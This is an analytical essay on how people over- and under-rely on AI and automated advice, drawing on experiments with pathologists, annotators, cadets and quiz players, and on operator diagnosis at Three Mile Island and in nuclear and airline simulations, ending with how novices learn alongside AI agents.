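Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring directly in an experiment that varied both AI advice and time pressure. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, which laboratories need to know before some genetic tests. Each person judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

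The advice reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (about 7%), someone who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, someone followed the AI from the wrong side to the right one. The difference between 38 and 29 is small enough to be chance, so although the estimates became more accurate overall, there is no sign that the advice improved this decision.

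Time pressure made people rely on the AI more. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The number of harmful changes stayed the same, at 19 of 280 in each condition. These errors averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but we can't conclude much from 19 widely scattered cases per condition.

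The AI's advice probably did not cause all 38 changes. A pathologist who judges the same image twice will sometimes land on different sides of 25% anyway, and the experiment cannot show how often this happened because nobody made both estimates without advice. On the other hand, the 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including many in which this error could not occur because the AI was right or the person had already been wrong. Among the cases where it could occur, the rate must be higher than 7%.

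### Errors that reviewers leave standing

Many people who work with AI now review finished answers instead of making estimates. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 2,784 online workers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement giving one of the figures "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the statements themselves to control the errors. They scored the workers on the last seven statements, four of which were wrong.

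The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a statement. The first three statements were either all correct or all wrong. And half of the workers could win a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Neither the opening errors nor the bonus made any clear difference, but having to supply a correction made workers reject fewer statements. They missed more errors as a result, but they also rejected fewer correct statements. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

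Among the 1,230 workers who had completed an earlier survey, those with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and the sceptics' advantage in accuracy depends heavily on how many statements were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors but also rejects 30% of correct statements, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. The sceptic judges 70% of statements correctly however many are wrong. The enthusiast judges about 69% correctly when four in seven are wrong, but 79% when only one in 20 is. Sceptics may therefore not be more accurate at work if errors are rarer there than in the experiment.

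A missed error doesn't always mean that the worker deferred to the computer. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they couldn't recognise without understanding the accounting rules. Many of them presumably didn't understand the rules and would have made the same mistakes without the computer. The experiment didn't measure how often this was the case, because it had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions.

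### When people reject good advice

Rejecting a correct answer can do as much harm as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

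In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The paper reports far higher rates of rejecting correct advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

These rejection figures greatly overstate distrust because they must include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI's advice, so there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis covered 516.

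About 258 of the 516 trials would have had correct advice. If the cadets were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where they scored 77%, they already agreed with that advice in about 199 trials. Subtracting those from the 229 rejections the paper counts leaves only about 30 real ones, out of 59 opportunities. By the same rough estimate, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 199 trials where they had been right. Rejecting correct advice is still the more common error, with roughly 30 cases against 20, or about half of the opportunities against a tenth.

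The 3.9% is too low for a related reason. About half of those trials had correct advice and could not produce the error. For the trials with wrong advice, the researchers' model gives error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They suggest that military training explains the difference. It may, but the cadets took the survey three years later, when people knew more about AI. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

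In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), by Gor, Sung and colleagues, experts were also slightly more inclined to reject good advice than accept bad advice. The study followed 23 experienced quiz players through tournaments in which each team had two AI teammates. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw both AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 of these decisions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. An AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time.

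Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them. They replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from the AI in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Even if all 1,440 decisions had been such cases, these rates would amount to only 56 and 24 errors.

The measure of over-reliance also leaves out the most common way of accepting advice. It counts only cases where a team gave up a correct answer, so a team without one can't be counted as over-relying, however little it checks. In about half the cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in one. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was wrong in more than a quarter of these cases.

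Some of the under-reliance in the tournament came from trusting an AI. When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other AI gave the correct one, the players failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The study counts this as rejecting advice, but it is also the clearest example here of people treating a computer's output as confirmation.

| Study | Did people answer before seeing the advice? | How often the advice was poor | Rate of following it | Share of what |
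|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, third case | No | One poor suggestion | 40% | Pilots who saw it at the start |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes, two weeks earlier | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 7% | All aided judgements |
| Beck and colleagues | No | Four of seven statements | 18% to 69% | Wrong statements, by type of error |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Yes, just before | About half of the trials | 3.9% | All easy trials with AI advice |
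| Gor and colleagues | Yes, just before | About 41% of AI answers | 1.7% | Cases where the first answer was right |

The percentages have different denominators, so we can't use them to rank these groups by how biased they are. Whether people answer before seeing the advice may also matter. In the two studies that found more rejection, people committed to an answer just before they saw the advice, so they had their own answer to defend. The pilots with automatic suggestions and the online workers started from the computer's answer. Comparing the studies can't isolate this effect, because the tasks and people also differed.

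### Carelessness or a reasonable response

Even a sensible person will sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, an operator working alone is right 80% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the operator's. The aid will be right and the operator wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases. The reverse will happen in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%.

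An operator who always accepts the computer's recommendation will therefore be right in 19 of the 23 cases where the two disagree. An experimenter would record the other four as automation bias, but an operator who always rejected the recommendation in those 23 cases would make 19 errors, nearly five times as many.

In the West Point experiment, by contrast, the advice was right only half of the time, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best to ignore it. That cadet would have shown no automation bias and would have rejected correct advice at the highest possible rate. The cadets didn't know how unreliable the advice was, but their reluctance to follow it helped them.

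For numerical estimates, the best weight depends on how accurate each source is. If the person's errors and the aid's errors are unrelated and neither leans in one direction, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{own}^2}{\sigma_{own}^2 + \sigma_{aid}^2}$$

where the two σs are the typical sizes of the errors. Two equally accurate sources deserve equal weight, which is the benchmark of 0.5 that Rosbach and colleagues cite. They add that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. By this standard, the pathologists' 0.41 without time pressure was not excessive.

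The pathologists' greater reliance on the AI under time pressure may also have been reasonable. Their unaided error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points with the countdown running, so the AI's estimate became relatively more valuable. If 0.41 was the right weight before, the formula gives about 0.47 with the countdown, assuming that the AI was equally accurate in both conditions. The observed weight was 0.48. Relying more on advice under pressure is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, though the pathologists may still have misjudged how much to rely on it, since 0.41 may have been wrong to begin with.

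Checking whether people rely on the aid more when it is right would give better evidence. The pathologists seem to have done so, since the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference could arise even if they couldn't tell when the AI was right, because a second look at the image might bring them closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI whenever it was accurate.

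The quiz players give clearer evidence of learning. When their two AIs disagreed, they improved at picking the correct one, from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Unlike the online workers, they regularly found out which answers had been right.

If routine checks are judged by weighing their effort against the consequences of a mistake, it is careless to ignore an inflow meter that takes seconds to read, but it may be sensible to skip a long assessment of an ordinary alarm. A good experiment would therefore also record which displays people opened, include a check that could expose the error, and vary how much effort the check took. If people were weighing effort against consequences, they would check more when checking became easier or mistakes became more serious.

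Some evidence supports the part about effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output took little effort compared with solving the task alone. The annotation experiment found no response to higher stakes, but a small prize for one worker in ten is a weak way to raise the stakes.

How people respond to a contrary reading they have seen is the most telling evidence of whether they were only saving effort. An operator who never looked at the inflow meter may have been saving time. But that wouldn't explain why an operator who sees that the inflow is too low to cause the displayed rise still concludes that the tank is filling. The closest example is the pilots who rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence but didn't question the forecast for the storms beside the eastern one. They had put in the effort,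 so saving effort can't fully explain their choice.

An operator can also have good reason to accept each recommendation without checking it, because the aid is usually right, but doing so removes the second check that the operator was meant to provide. Suppose that an aid gives wrong advice in one alarm out of 1,000, and that the plant's designers count on the operator to catch 80% of these errors. They expect the plant to act on wrong advice once in 5,000 alarms. If the operator accepts every recommendation, the plant will act on wrong advice once in 1,000 alarms.

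More reliable aids make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose aid is nearly always right has good reason to accept its next recommendation and little practice at noticing the aid's mistakes.

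## Why novel situations require the full assessment, and how operators miss them

An operator's stored rules, like many of the answers in a decision aid, come from past situations. In a novel situation, the operator has no valid rule and has to work out what is happening, what could follow and which goal comes first to find a sound response. Operators do this only if they realise that their rules don't apply, which is much easier to notice in some novel situations than in others.

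### Strange events and familiar-looking ones

Suppose the level display on the solvent tank starts jumping between 0 and 4 metres every few seconds. No practised response comes to mind, so the operator stops and looks for an explanation.

Suppose instead the sensor fails and its reading drifts upward to 3.5 metres. The display, the alarm and the aid's recommendation are the same as when too much liquid is flowing in. The operator immediately thinks of closing the inflow valve, but doing only that will run the pump dry.

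The drifting sensor is more dangerous than a jumping display because nothing about it prompts a full assessment, whereas a jump makes the operator uncertain straight away.

Novel events that look familiar can therefore cause most of the missed assessments, even if most novel events look strange. Suppose that out of ten novel events, eight look strange and two look familiar. If operators start a full assessment in 90% of the strange events but only 10% of the familiar-looking ones, they will miss an average of 0.8 strange events and 1.8 familiar-looking ones. The familiar-looking events then account for more than two-thirds of the misses.

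### Three Mile Island

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania applied a familiar rule to a rising water level while the reactor was losing its cooling water. The rule was to try not to let water fill the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explained that this water is at 500 to 600°F (about 260 to 315°C) and that the pressurizer holds part water and part steam. The steam acts as a cushion, and without it a small change in the volume of water can change the pressure sharply.

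At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the power used to open the valve was off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

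Steam kept escaping through the valve. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. The water level there rose even though the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had no instrument for the water level around the core, because the vessel holding the core is always full in normal operation. They assumed a high level in the pressurizer meant water covered the core.

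The pressurizer was close to filling up, so the operators cut back the water that emergency pumps were adding. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, about 700 gallons a minute were then leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through an ordinary drain line, while one pump added 50. The system was therefore losing a net total of over 750 gallons (about 2,800 litres) a minute.

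That rate can't have lasted long. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local watchdog group TMIA, puts the loss at 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. That was still more than a third of the water in the system.

In a full assessment, the operators would have compared the rising level with other readings. They could have considered at least three explanations: too much water, shrinkage of the system's water as it cooled, and a leak from the top of the pressurizer.

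| What happened | Too much water | Water cooling and shrinking | Leak from the top of the pressurizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurizer level rose | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Pressure fell | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Coolant temperature stayed constant | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| The tank that collects steam from the relief valve kept filling | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

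An article published by the American Institute of Physics argued that the falling pressure and constant temperature should have clearly alerted the operators to a loss of coolant. There was also evidence of where the water was going. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, steam from the stuck valve filled the collecting tank, and about 15 minutes into the accident the pressure opened the tank's own relief valve.

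The article also concluded that the level indicator was probably working correctly. In the solvent tank, the sensor is wrong, and a second level reading reveals the fault. At Three Mile Island, a second level reading would have matched the first, so the operators needed to question what a high level meant.

As the pressure fell, the main cooling pumps began to vibrate and the staff turned them off. With no circulation and little emergency water coming in, the coolant level around the core dropped and the core partly melted. The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve in the same line. They took more than four hours to realise that cutting back the emergency water had been a mistake. The NRC reports that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

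The table makes the diagnosis look easier than it was. It has four rows, but the operators faced a control room full of alarms and a light that seemed to rule out the correct explanation, and they were trying to follow a safety rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that they "fixated" on the high level, but that doesn't explain why the other readings didn't change their minds.

### Crews who saw every symptom

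After the accident, designers increasingly based emergency procedures on symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could respond without first identifying the event. Rasmussen and Goodstein compared these procedures to a naturalist's field guide, which leads the reader to an answer through a fixed series of questions. If the questions cover every case, operators need only follow them.

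*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested this at two US nuclear plants. Crews of four or five people went through two difficult emergencies in training simulators, and the versions differed between the plants. The researchers filmed the crews and analysed 38 cases for anything they did that was not specified in the procedures.

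One emergency included a leak much like the one at Three Mile Island. The crews had lost the water supply to the steam generators and were cooling the plant quickly to restore it. Meanwhile, a relief valve on the pressurizer began to leak. At first the level and pressure both fell, which the cooling would have caused anyway, and three crews said aloud that the cooling explained the drop. Later the level rose while the pressure kept falling, which cooling could not explain. The procedure contained no guidance on finding the leak.

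Five of the eight crews in one version of this emergency identified the leak and three never did, although all eight had noticed the main symptoms. The report's summary mentions difficulty in only about 10% of cases because it counts the worst crew in each version. The three-in-eight figure is more relevant to whether operators recognise a familiar-looking event as new.

Two of these crews saw the same readings and reached different conclusions. In one, an operator noticed the level rising unusually fast, and the supervisor reasoned that any leak had to be in the steam at the top of the pressurizer. Somebody suggested closing the backup valve to test this, and when they did, the pressure in the collecting tank stopped rising. This took about five minutes.

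The other crew saw the level reach 100% and the pressure in the collecting tank shoot up until a safety disc burst. They treated these as separate problems. Ten minutes after first noticing the rising level, they were discussing whether a pump seal had failed, and they never considered closing the backup valve.

The second emergency shows how much can depend on a single early cue. Reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure system outside the containment building and eventually burst a pipe there. Less than 30 seconds before the reactor shut down, an alarm on the low-pressure system sounded among many others. At one plant, five of 11 crews noticed this alarm, and all five then checked that system's instruments. Of the six that missed it, only one found the abnormal readings. Four of the six did not identify the problem until an instructor playing a colleague in another building phoned and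 described it or gave a strong clue. In a real accident, this delay would matter because the crew can isolate the leak only before the pipe bursts.

Crews also struggled to rank goals. In the emergency with the leaking relief valve, they could have started an emergency cooling system by hand, which would have improved conditions around the core but might have delayed restoring the normal means of removing heat. The procedure left the decision to their judgement. Most did not recognise that they had a choice, few showed any sign of weighing the two goals, and most let conditions deteriorate until a more explicit instruction applied.

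The researchers chose these emergencies because the procedures did not fully cover them, so the results can't show how often such gaps occur in real plants. The crews were also in training and probably expected something to go wrong. They might have been slower to suspect a second fault on a quiet night.

### When a correct answer stops being correct

An operator may also assess a situation correctly and then fail to notice that it has changed. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) examined an example of this in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*. They reanalysed recordings of five crews of licensed operators, each with three to five members, in two scenarios run in 2014 on a simulator in Halden, Norway.

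In one scenario, a small leak opened in a steam generator 12 minutes in. A leak in another generator began at 20 minutes and grew into a full rupture by 40. A crew that thought only one generator was leaking was right for the first eight minutes, but after that the larger leak hid the smaller one. Crews had a familiar and plausible explanation for the extra readings, because radiation detectors on a sound generator can pick up radiation from a damaged neighbour, which operators call "shine".

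Only two of the five crews discovered that both generators had leaks, and one of them found out because a colleague outside the control room phoned with the sample results. Two of the other crews suspected a second leak and ordered samples but never asked for the results. In the last crew, two people repeatedly suggested a test, but their supervisor believed something else and they did not pursue it. Some crews changed their minds about which generator was leaking but never questioned whether only one was leaking.

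The crew that found both leaks without outside prompting talked about the "ruptured steam generator or generators" and kept asking for other sources of information. The expert who rated the performances gave this crew the highest average score, 4.7 out of 5, while the others scored between 2.7 and 3.8.

The other scenario, which involved leaks outside the containment building, shows how easy it is to read too much into such scores. Two of the three ratings that make up each overall score are for identifying the leaks, so crews that looked for them were bound to do better. Two crews put considerable effort into finding the leaks, although the procedures did not require it, and scored 4.0 and 2.5 overall. The two that made no attempt scored 2.3 and 2.0. On cooling the plant, the crews that searched scored 4 and 1, and those that didn't scored 4 and 3. Searching helped the crews understand the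 situation, but there is no sign in this small sample that it helped them cool the reactor.

Andersen and colleagues attribute much of the crews' behaviour to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They also suspect that the procedures made this bias worse. All five crews tried to get samples early in the scenario with two leaking generators, but most gave up once they started following the emergency procedures. The study had only five crews, and a researcher was looking for biases, so this explanation is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding.

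Massaiu (2018), in *Naturalistic decision making in process control*, describes a similar pattern in other Halden simulations. Crews normally alternate between following the procedure closely and stepping back to interpret the plant as a whole. He uses the term "persistent narrowing" for cases where a crew realises it has a problem and starts discussing it, but then goes back to following the steps literally. Stepping back becomes harder as the crew falls further behind events. So even a crew that notices something strange may not complete an assessment.

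An analysis of 74 critical decisions by four crews found that the crews nearly always chose a wrong procedure while in this state and when the written guidance was loose. The researchers selected these crews because they had the most difficulties, and judged their state of mind from the same performances they were trying to explain. The pattern could therefore be weaker in crews in general.

### When shortcuts went with better decisions

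One study of experienced people in an unfamiliar situation seems to contradict the case for a full assessment. In *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015) studied ten operations controllers and five duty managers at a European airline, whose job is to decide which flights to delay, cancel or divert. The participants thought aloud while they dealt with an invented but severe disruption, in which heavy winter precipitation sharply reduced the airport's capacity. The researchers checked that nothing comparable had happened there in ten years.

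The researchers placed each statement on a version of the decision ladder and counted people's moves between its states of knowledge. They classified a move to the next state around the outside of the ladder as knowledge-based, and any other move as rule-based. About 69% of the moves were rule-based. Only 17% of the statements concerned options and goals, while 49% concerned understanding the situation.

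Two expert controllers then ranked the 15 plans. People who made more knowledge-based moves tended to produce worse plans (rank correlation −0.52). Richters and colleagues suggest that successful controllers divided the unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. For example, they separated departure delays from arrival delays, then treated the limits on crew working hours as a separate problem. They recognised a response to each part and adjusted these responses until the whole plan worked.

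This explanation is plausible, but the correlation could also arise because people who don't know a good response have to reason more and may well produce worse plans. With only 15 people in the sample, a correlation of −0.52 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8.

The researchers labelled any move that did not follow the outside of the ladder as rule-based. This included three of the eight most common moves, which went backwards, for example from a planned action to another look at the situation. Such moves may be the kind of checking that a full assessment needs, so the count can't separate controllers who acted on their first idea from those who repeatedly tested it.

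The controllers also faced an event that looked strange rather than familiar. The researchers described the weather to them and hid no second problem, and the controllers had no reason to distrust their data. An operator who divides the Three Mile Island accident into familiar parts concludes that "the relief valve has closed" and "the pressurizer is too full", and responds incorrectly to both. Using rules for the parts of a new problem seems sensible as long as somebody checks that the parts are what they appear to be and that the responses work together.

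### Why a decision aid may fail in the same cases

When operators don't recognise a situation, a decision aid may not recognise it either. Rasmussen and Goodstein were sceptical of aids that match alarms to a designer's stored analysis of possible disturbances, warning that these risk giving "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events". The operator already knows what to do in frequent situations, while the designer may not have foreseen a rare event, or may have foreseen it without the repair work or second fault that accompanies it this time.

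Roth and colleagues studied procedures on paper, but these were also stored advice, and the simulations showed several ways it failed. One plant had a procedure for coolant leaking outside the containment building, but several crews could not get to it by following the instructions. Getting to it depended on which symptoms had appeared by the time a crew reached a particular step.

Another step contained an error that, if followed literally, sent crews to the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube when radiation readings were *not* high. One crew noticed the error and ignored it. In a third case, crews had just restored the water supply to the steam generators, and the next steps would have cut it off again. Most crews saw that these steps were inappropriate. In all three cases, crews needed their own understanding of the plant to use the advice safely.

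A decision aid trained on past examples learns from the cases in its data rather than from an explicit list of events, and it may give an ordinary-looking answer to a case unlike any of them. An AI system that can reason about how the plant works may handle an unanticipated event better, but it still depends on the readings it receives. If its only input is the level in the solvent tank, it can't tell that the level sensor is wrong, however well it reasons.

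The aid's overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose one case in 50 is novel, and the aid is right in 97% of familiar cases but only 30% of novel ones. It will be right in 95.7% of cases overall. An operator who knows only that figure will trust the aid far too much in novel cases.

Agreement between the operator and the aid may not help either. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the operator's quick judgement and the aid are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are right 99.7% of the time when they agree. But if a familiar appearance misleads both in the same cases, they always agree and are still wrong 5% of the time, so checking the aid against the quick judgement adds confidence but no accuracy.

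Recent experiments with AI provide only indirect evidence about this. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates but were still influenced by them. However, an image can be difficult for an AI even if it resembles the AI's training data, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when a case is new to the AI.

### Securing a safe state before diagnosing

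Some emergencies leave no time for a full assessment. Rasmussen and Goodstein accepted that people can't be responsible for actions that a plant needs almost immediately, and that designers have to automate these. At Three Mile Island, for example, the reactor shut down automatically, without anyone having to work out why first.

But many emergencies last much longer than the first response. The simulator crew that found the leaking relief valve took about five minutes to do so, and the leak at Three Mile Island continued for more than two hours. In the Halden scenario with leaks outside the containment building, the crews that looked for the leaks went through the procedures about as quickly as the others.

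A crew can also divide the work. In the simulations of coolant leaking outside the containment building, some of Roth and colleagues' crews split up, with one group looking for the leak while the other continued with the procedure. Other crews alternated between the two tasks. At one plant, the crews that split up took an average of 34 minutes to reach the procedure for cooling the plant, and those that alternated took 42. At the other plant, the averages were 32 and 56 minutes. Diagnosis evidently need not delay everything else, although only six crews in total split up, and they may simply have been better crews.

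A single operator can gain time by first putting the system into a state that is safe whatever the cause, and then diagnosing the problem. Rasmussen and Goodstein recommended this order for emergencies. For example, closing the inflow valve on the solvent tank gives the operator 40 minutes instead of 10 to find out whether the level reading is correct.

Emergency procedures in nuclear plants apply the same idea on a larger scale. Roth and colleagues concluded that even crews who followed them by rote would eventually have prevented severe core damage, but only after conditions had become much worse. In one version of the emergency with the leaking relief valve, the water level in the reactor vessel would have dropped below 40% before the procedure directed crews to deal with it.

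Leaving the emergency pumps on at Three Mile Island would have been a good example of this approach. According to TMIA, it would have made the accident a minor inconvenience, even if the operators had never discovered the stuck valve. But they didn't leave the pumps on, because they believed that a full pressurizer was itself a danger. A general rule to leave automatic safety systems running would have helped here, but it needs exceptions, and operators have to do some diagnosis to decide whether one applies. In Roth's simulations, crews who had just restored the normal cooling had good reason not to start an emergency system. Two crews also chose not to start it when they did have a leak, because they thought the cooling explained their readings.

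A safe state may also need continued support. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the plant is safe only while cooling continues. Closing the tank's inflow valve may be safe for only 40 minutes. Operators therefore need to know how long a temporary measure will last and what would make it fail sooner.

Sometimes operators can't reach a safe state without identifying the fault. The Halden crews had to cool the plant using the steam generators, but releasing steam from a damaged one would send radioactive material into the atmosphere, so they had to know which generators were leaking before they could choose a safe way to cool the plant. An airline, by contrast, can't pause its operation to think when aircraft are already on their way to an airport that has no room for them. One of the controllers Richters and colleagues studied had to choose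 between leaving flights at their departure airports and diverting them elsewhere, and either choice would create new problems.

Securing a safe state first also doesn't help operators who don't know they have left one. For example, an operator whose level sensor is stuck at a normal reading has no reason to close the valve. Alerts that point out unusual combinations of readings can help, as can practice with rare failures, because both give operators a reason to look before the situation feels like an emergency.

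## Why novices need the full sequence and how assistance affects their learning

Even an ordinary alarm is new to a novice, who has no valid stored rule for it. A trainee in the first week therefore has to assess nearly every situation fully, with much less knowledge than an experienced operator has.

### What a novice lacks

A trainee who sees the high-level alarm on the solvent tank for the first time may already know a rule for it, such as a colleague's advice to cut the inflow when the level is high. But a rule learned this way seldom includes the cases where it fails, so the trainee can't tell whether it applies this time.

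The trainee also lacks a mental model of the tank. They may know that the pump draws liquid out but not have worked out how soon it will run dry once the inflow stops. They also don't know what is normal, so a meter reading means little to them. An operator who has watched the inflow meter for months knows that it reads 30 cubic metres an hour when the level is steady, and may find the same reading odd when the level is climbing.

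People learn what is normal mostly by seeing many cases, which makes it hard to teach. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) makes this point about trainee radiologists, who need repeated exposure to mammograms and are still learning to recognize patterns and developing their thresholds for calling something suspicious.

Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2023), in *On the Appropriate Participant Expertise for Display Evaluation Studies*, used the decision ladder to compare novice and expert air traffic controllers step by step. They expected novices to need more effort for observation, to identify the state of the traffic only coarsely, and to miss some threats and exaggerate others when interpreting the consequences. They thought a novice's judgement would probably be invalid at the top of the ladder, where a controller may have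 to decide whether to divert flights because a runway has closed.

This comparison is based largely on reasoning from the ladder, since the researchers didn't measure each step. Novices have the advantage in one entry, because experts look only for the information they need and, in an unlikely situation, may miss something that a beginner finds by luck while searching less efficiently.

### How working through the sequence teaches

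Suppose the tank really is filling too fast, and the trainee works through the whole case with an instructor. The inflow meter reads 60 and the outflow meter 30. The trainee decides to close the inflow valve and predicts that the level will fall by a metre in the next ten minutes. It falls by half a metre. The trainee can now correct their model, because with the inflow shut off, the pump lowers the level by 3 metres an hour, half the rate they expected.

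The prediction makes this feedback useful. A trainee who closed the valve because a decision aid recommended it would also see the level fall, but would learn little more than that the valve works.

Repeating the sequence also teaches trainees what is normal, because they read the flow meters and the maintenance log every time. It can also improve the rule they eventually use. A trainee who has checked the inflow in each case may end up with the rule "if the level and the inflow are both high, cut the inflow". This is almost as quick to apply as "if the level is high, cut the inflow", but it doesn't lead the trainee to cut the inflow when the sensor has drifted and the inflow is normal.

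Working through cases gives trainees a chance to notice that a rule they are still forming is missing a condition. It doesn't guarantee a sound rule, since Rasmussen argued that automatic routines develop alongside reasoning rather than out of it.

Some parts of the job are worth making automatic. *Training for reflective expertise* describes a method that separates skills that stay the same in every case from skills that vary. Trainees practise the constant skills until the rules become automatic. They practise the varying ones under conditions meant to build schemas, which are general knowledge structures they can apply to new problems. The paper predicts that this method improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, and discusses fault-management training in the process industry as support.

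Ordinary work can't provide all the practice a trainee needs. If the tank alarm sounds 250 times a year and the sensor is at fault once in 1,000 alarms, a trainee has a 78% chance of not encountering a faulty sensor in the first year. An instructor who wants the trainee to learn about this exception has to stage it.

### Whether novices really reason it through

Rasmussen and Goodstein believed that it was mostly novices who went through the whole decision sequence. But a novice who needs to make a full assessment may instead guess, follow a procedure by rote or accept what a computer recommends.

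Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied this choice by asking 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while doing the same data-science task with the same AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step work. Five were data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The researchers classed eight as experts and 12 as novices based on the participants' ratings of their own data-science experience and confidence, so a designer with ten years in the job could be a novice at this task.

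The task came from a real hiring test. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype model that predicts which employees will leave a company, whereas job applicants got several days and no AI. Participants were told in the instructions that the dataset did not record who had left, so they had to create a substitute for that information.

When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it produced an analysis that looked complete but was flawed. It built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, an error data scientists call label leakage. For example, someone might label every employee who attends fewer than five hours of meetings a week a "leaver", and then give the model each employee's meeting hours. The model would identify the "leavers" almost perfectly, but that accuracy wouldn't show whether it could predict who actually leaves. In the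 agent's analysis, leakage produced accuracy figures of about 90% or more, which a novice could easily take as a sign of success. An expert who reasoned about the figure might find it suspiciously high.

Four of the eight experts began by exploring the data and breaking the problem into parts, but only one of the 12 novices did. Six novices began by pasting the instructions into the agent, and the other five began by asking it questions. At the review stage, four experts and no novices examined the agent's work critically and told it what to change.

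One senior designer sent the agent only two prompts during the session, first pasting in the instructions and asking for a plan, then asking whether the result met the requirements. The agent delivered everything the task required, but the designer couldn't explain any of it afterwards.

In this unfamiliar situation, more of the experts (four of eight) than the novices (one of 12) went through the full ladder, the opposite of what Rasmussen and Goodstein's remark suggests. The difference could be due to chance. The novices Rasmussen and Goodstein described also had no AI agent to hand the problem to, so the claim may have been truer in 1987 than it is now.

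Some novices didn't know what to ask or how to judge the answer, so carelessness doesn't fully explain what the novices did. One distrusted AI more than anyone else in the study did and felt uncomfortable delegating, but saw no alternative. Another spent the session trying to understand the problem and built almost nothing.

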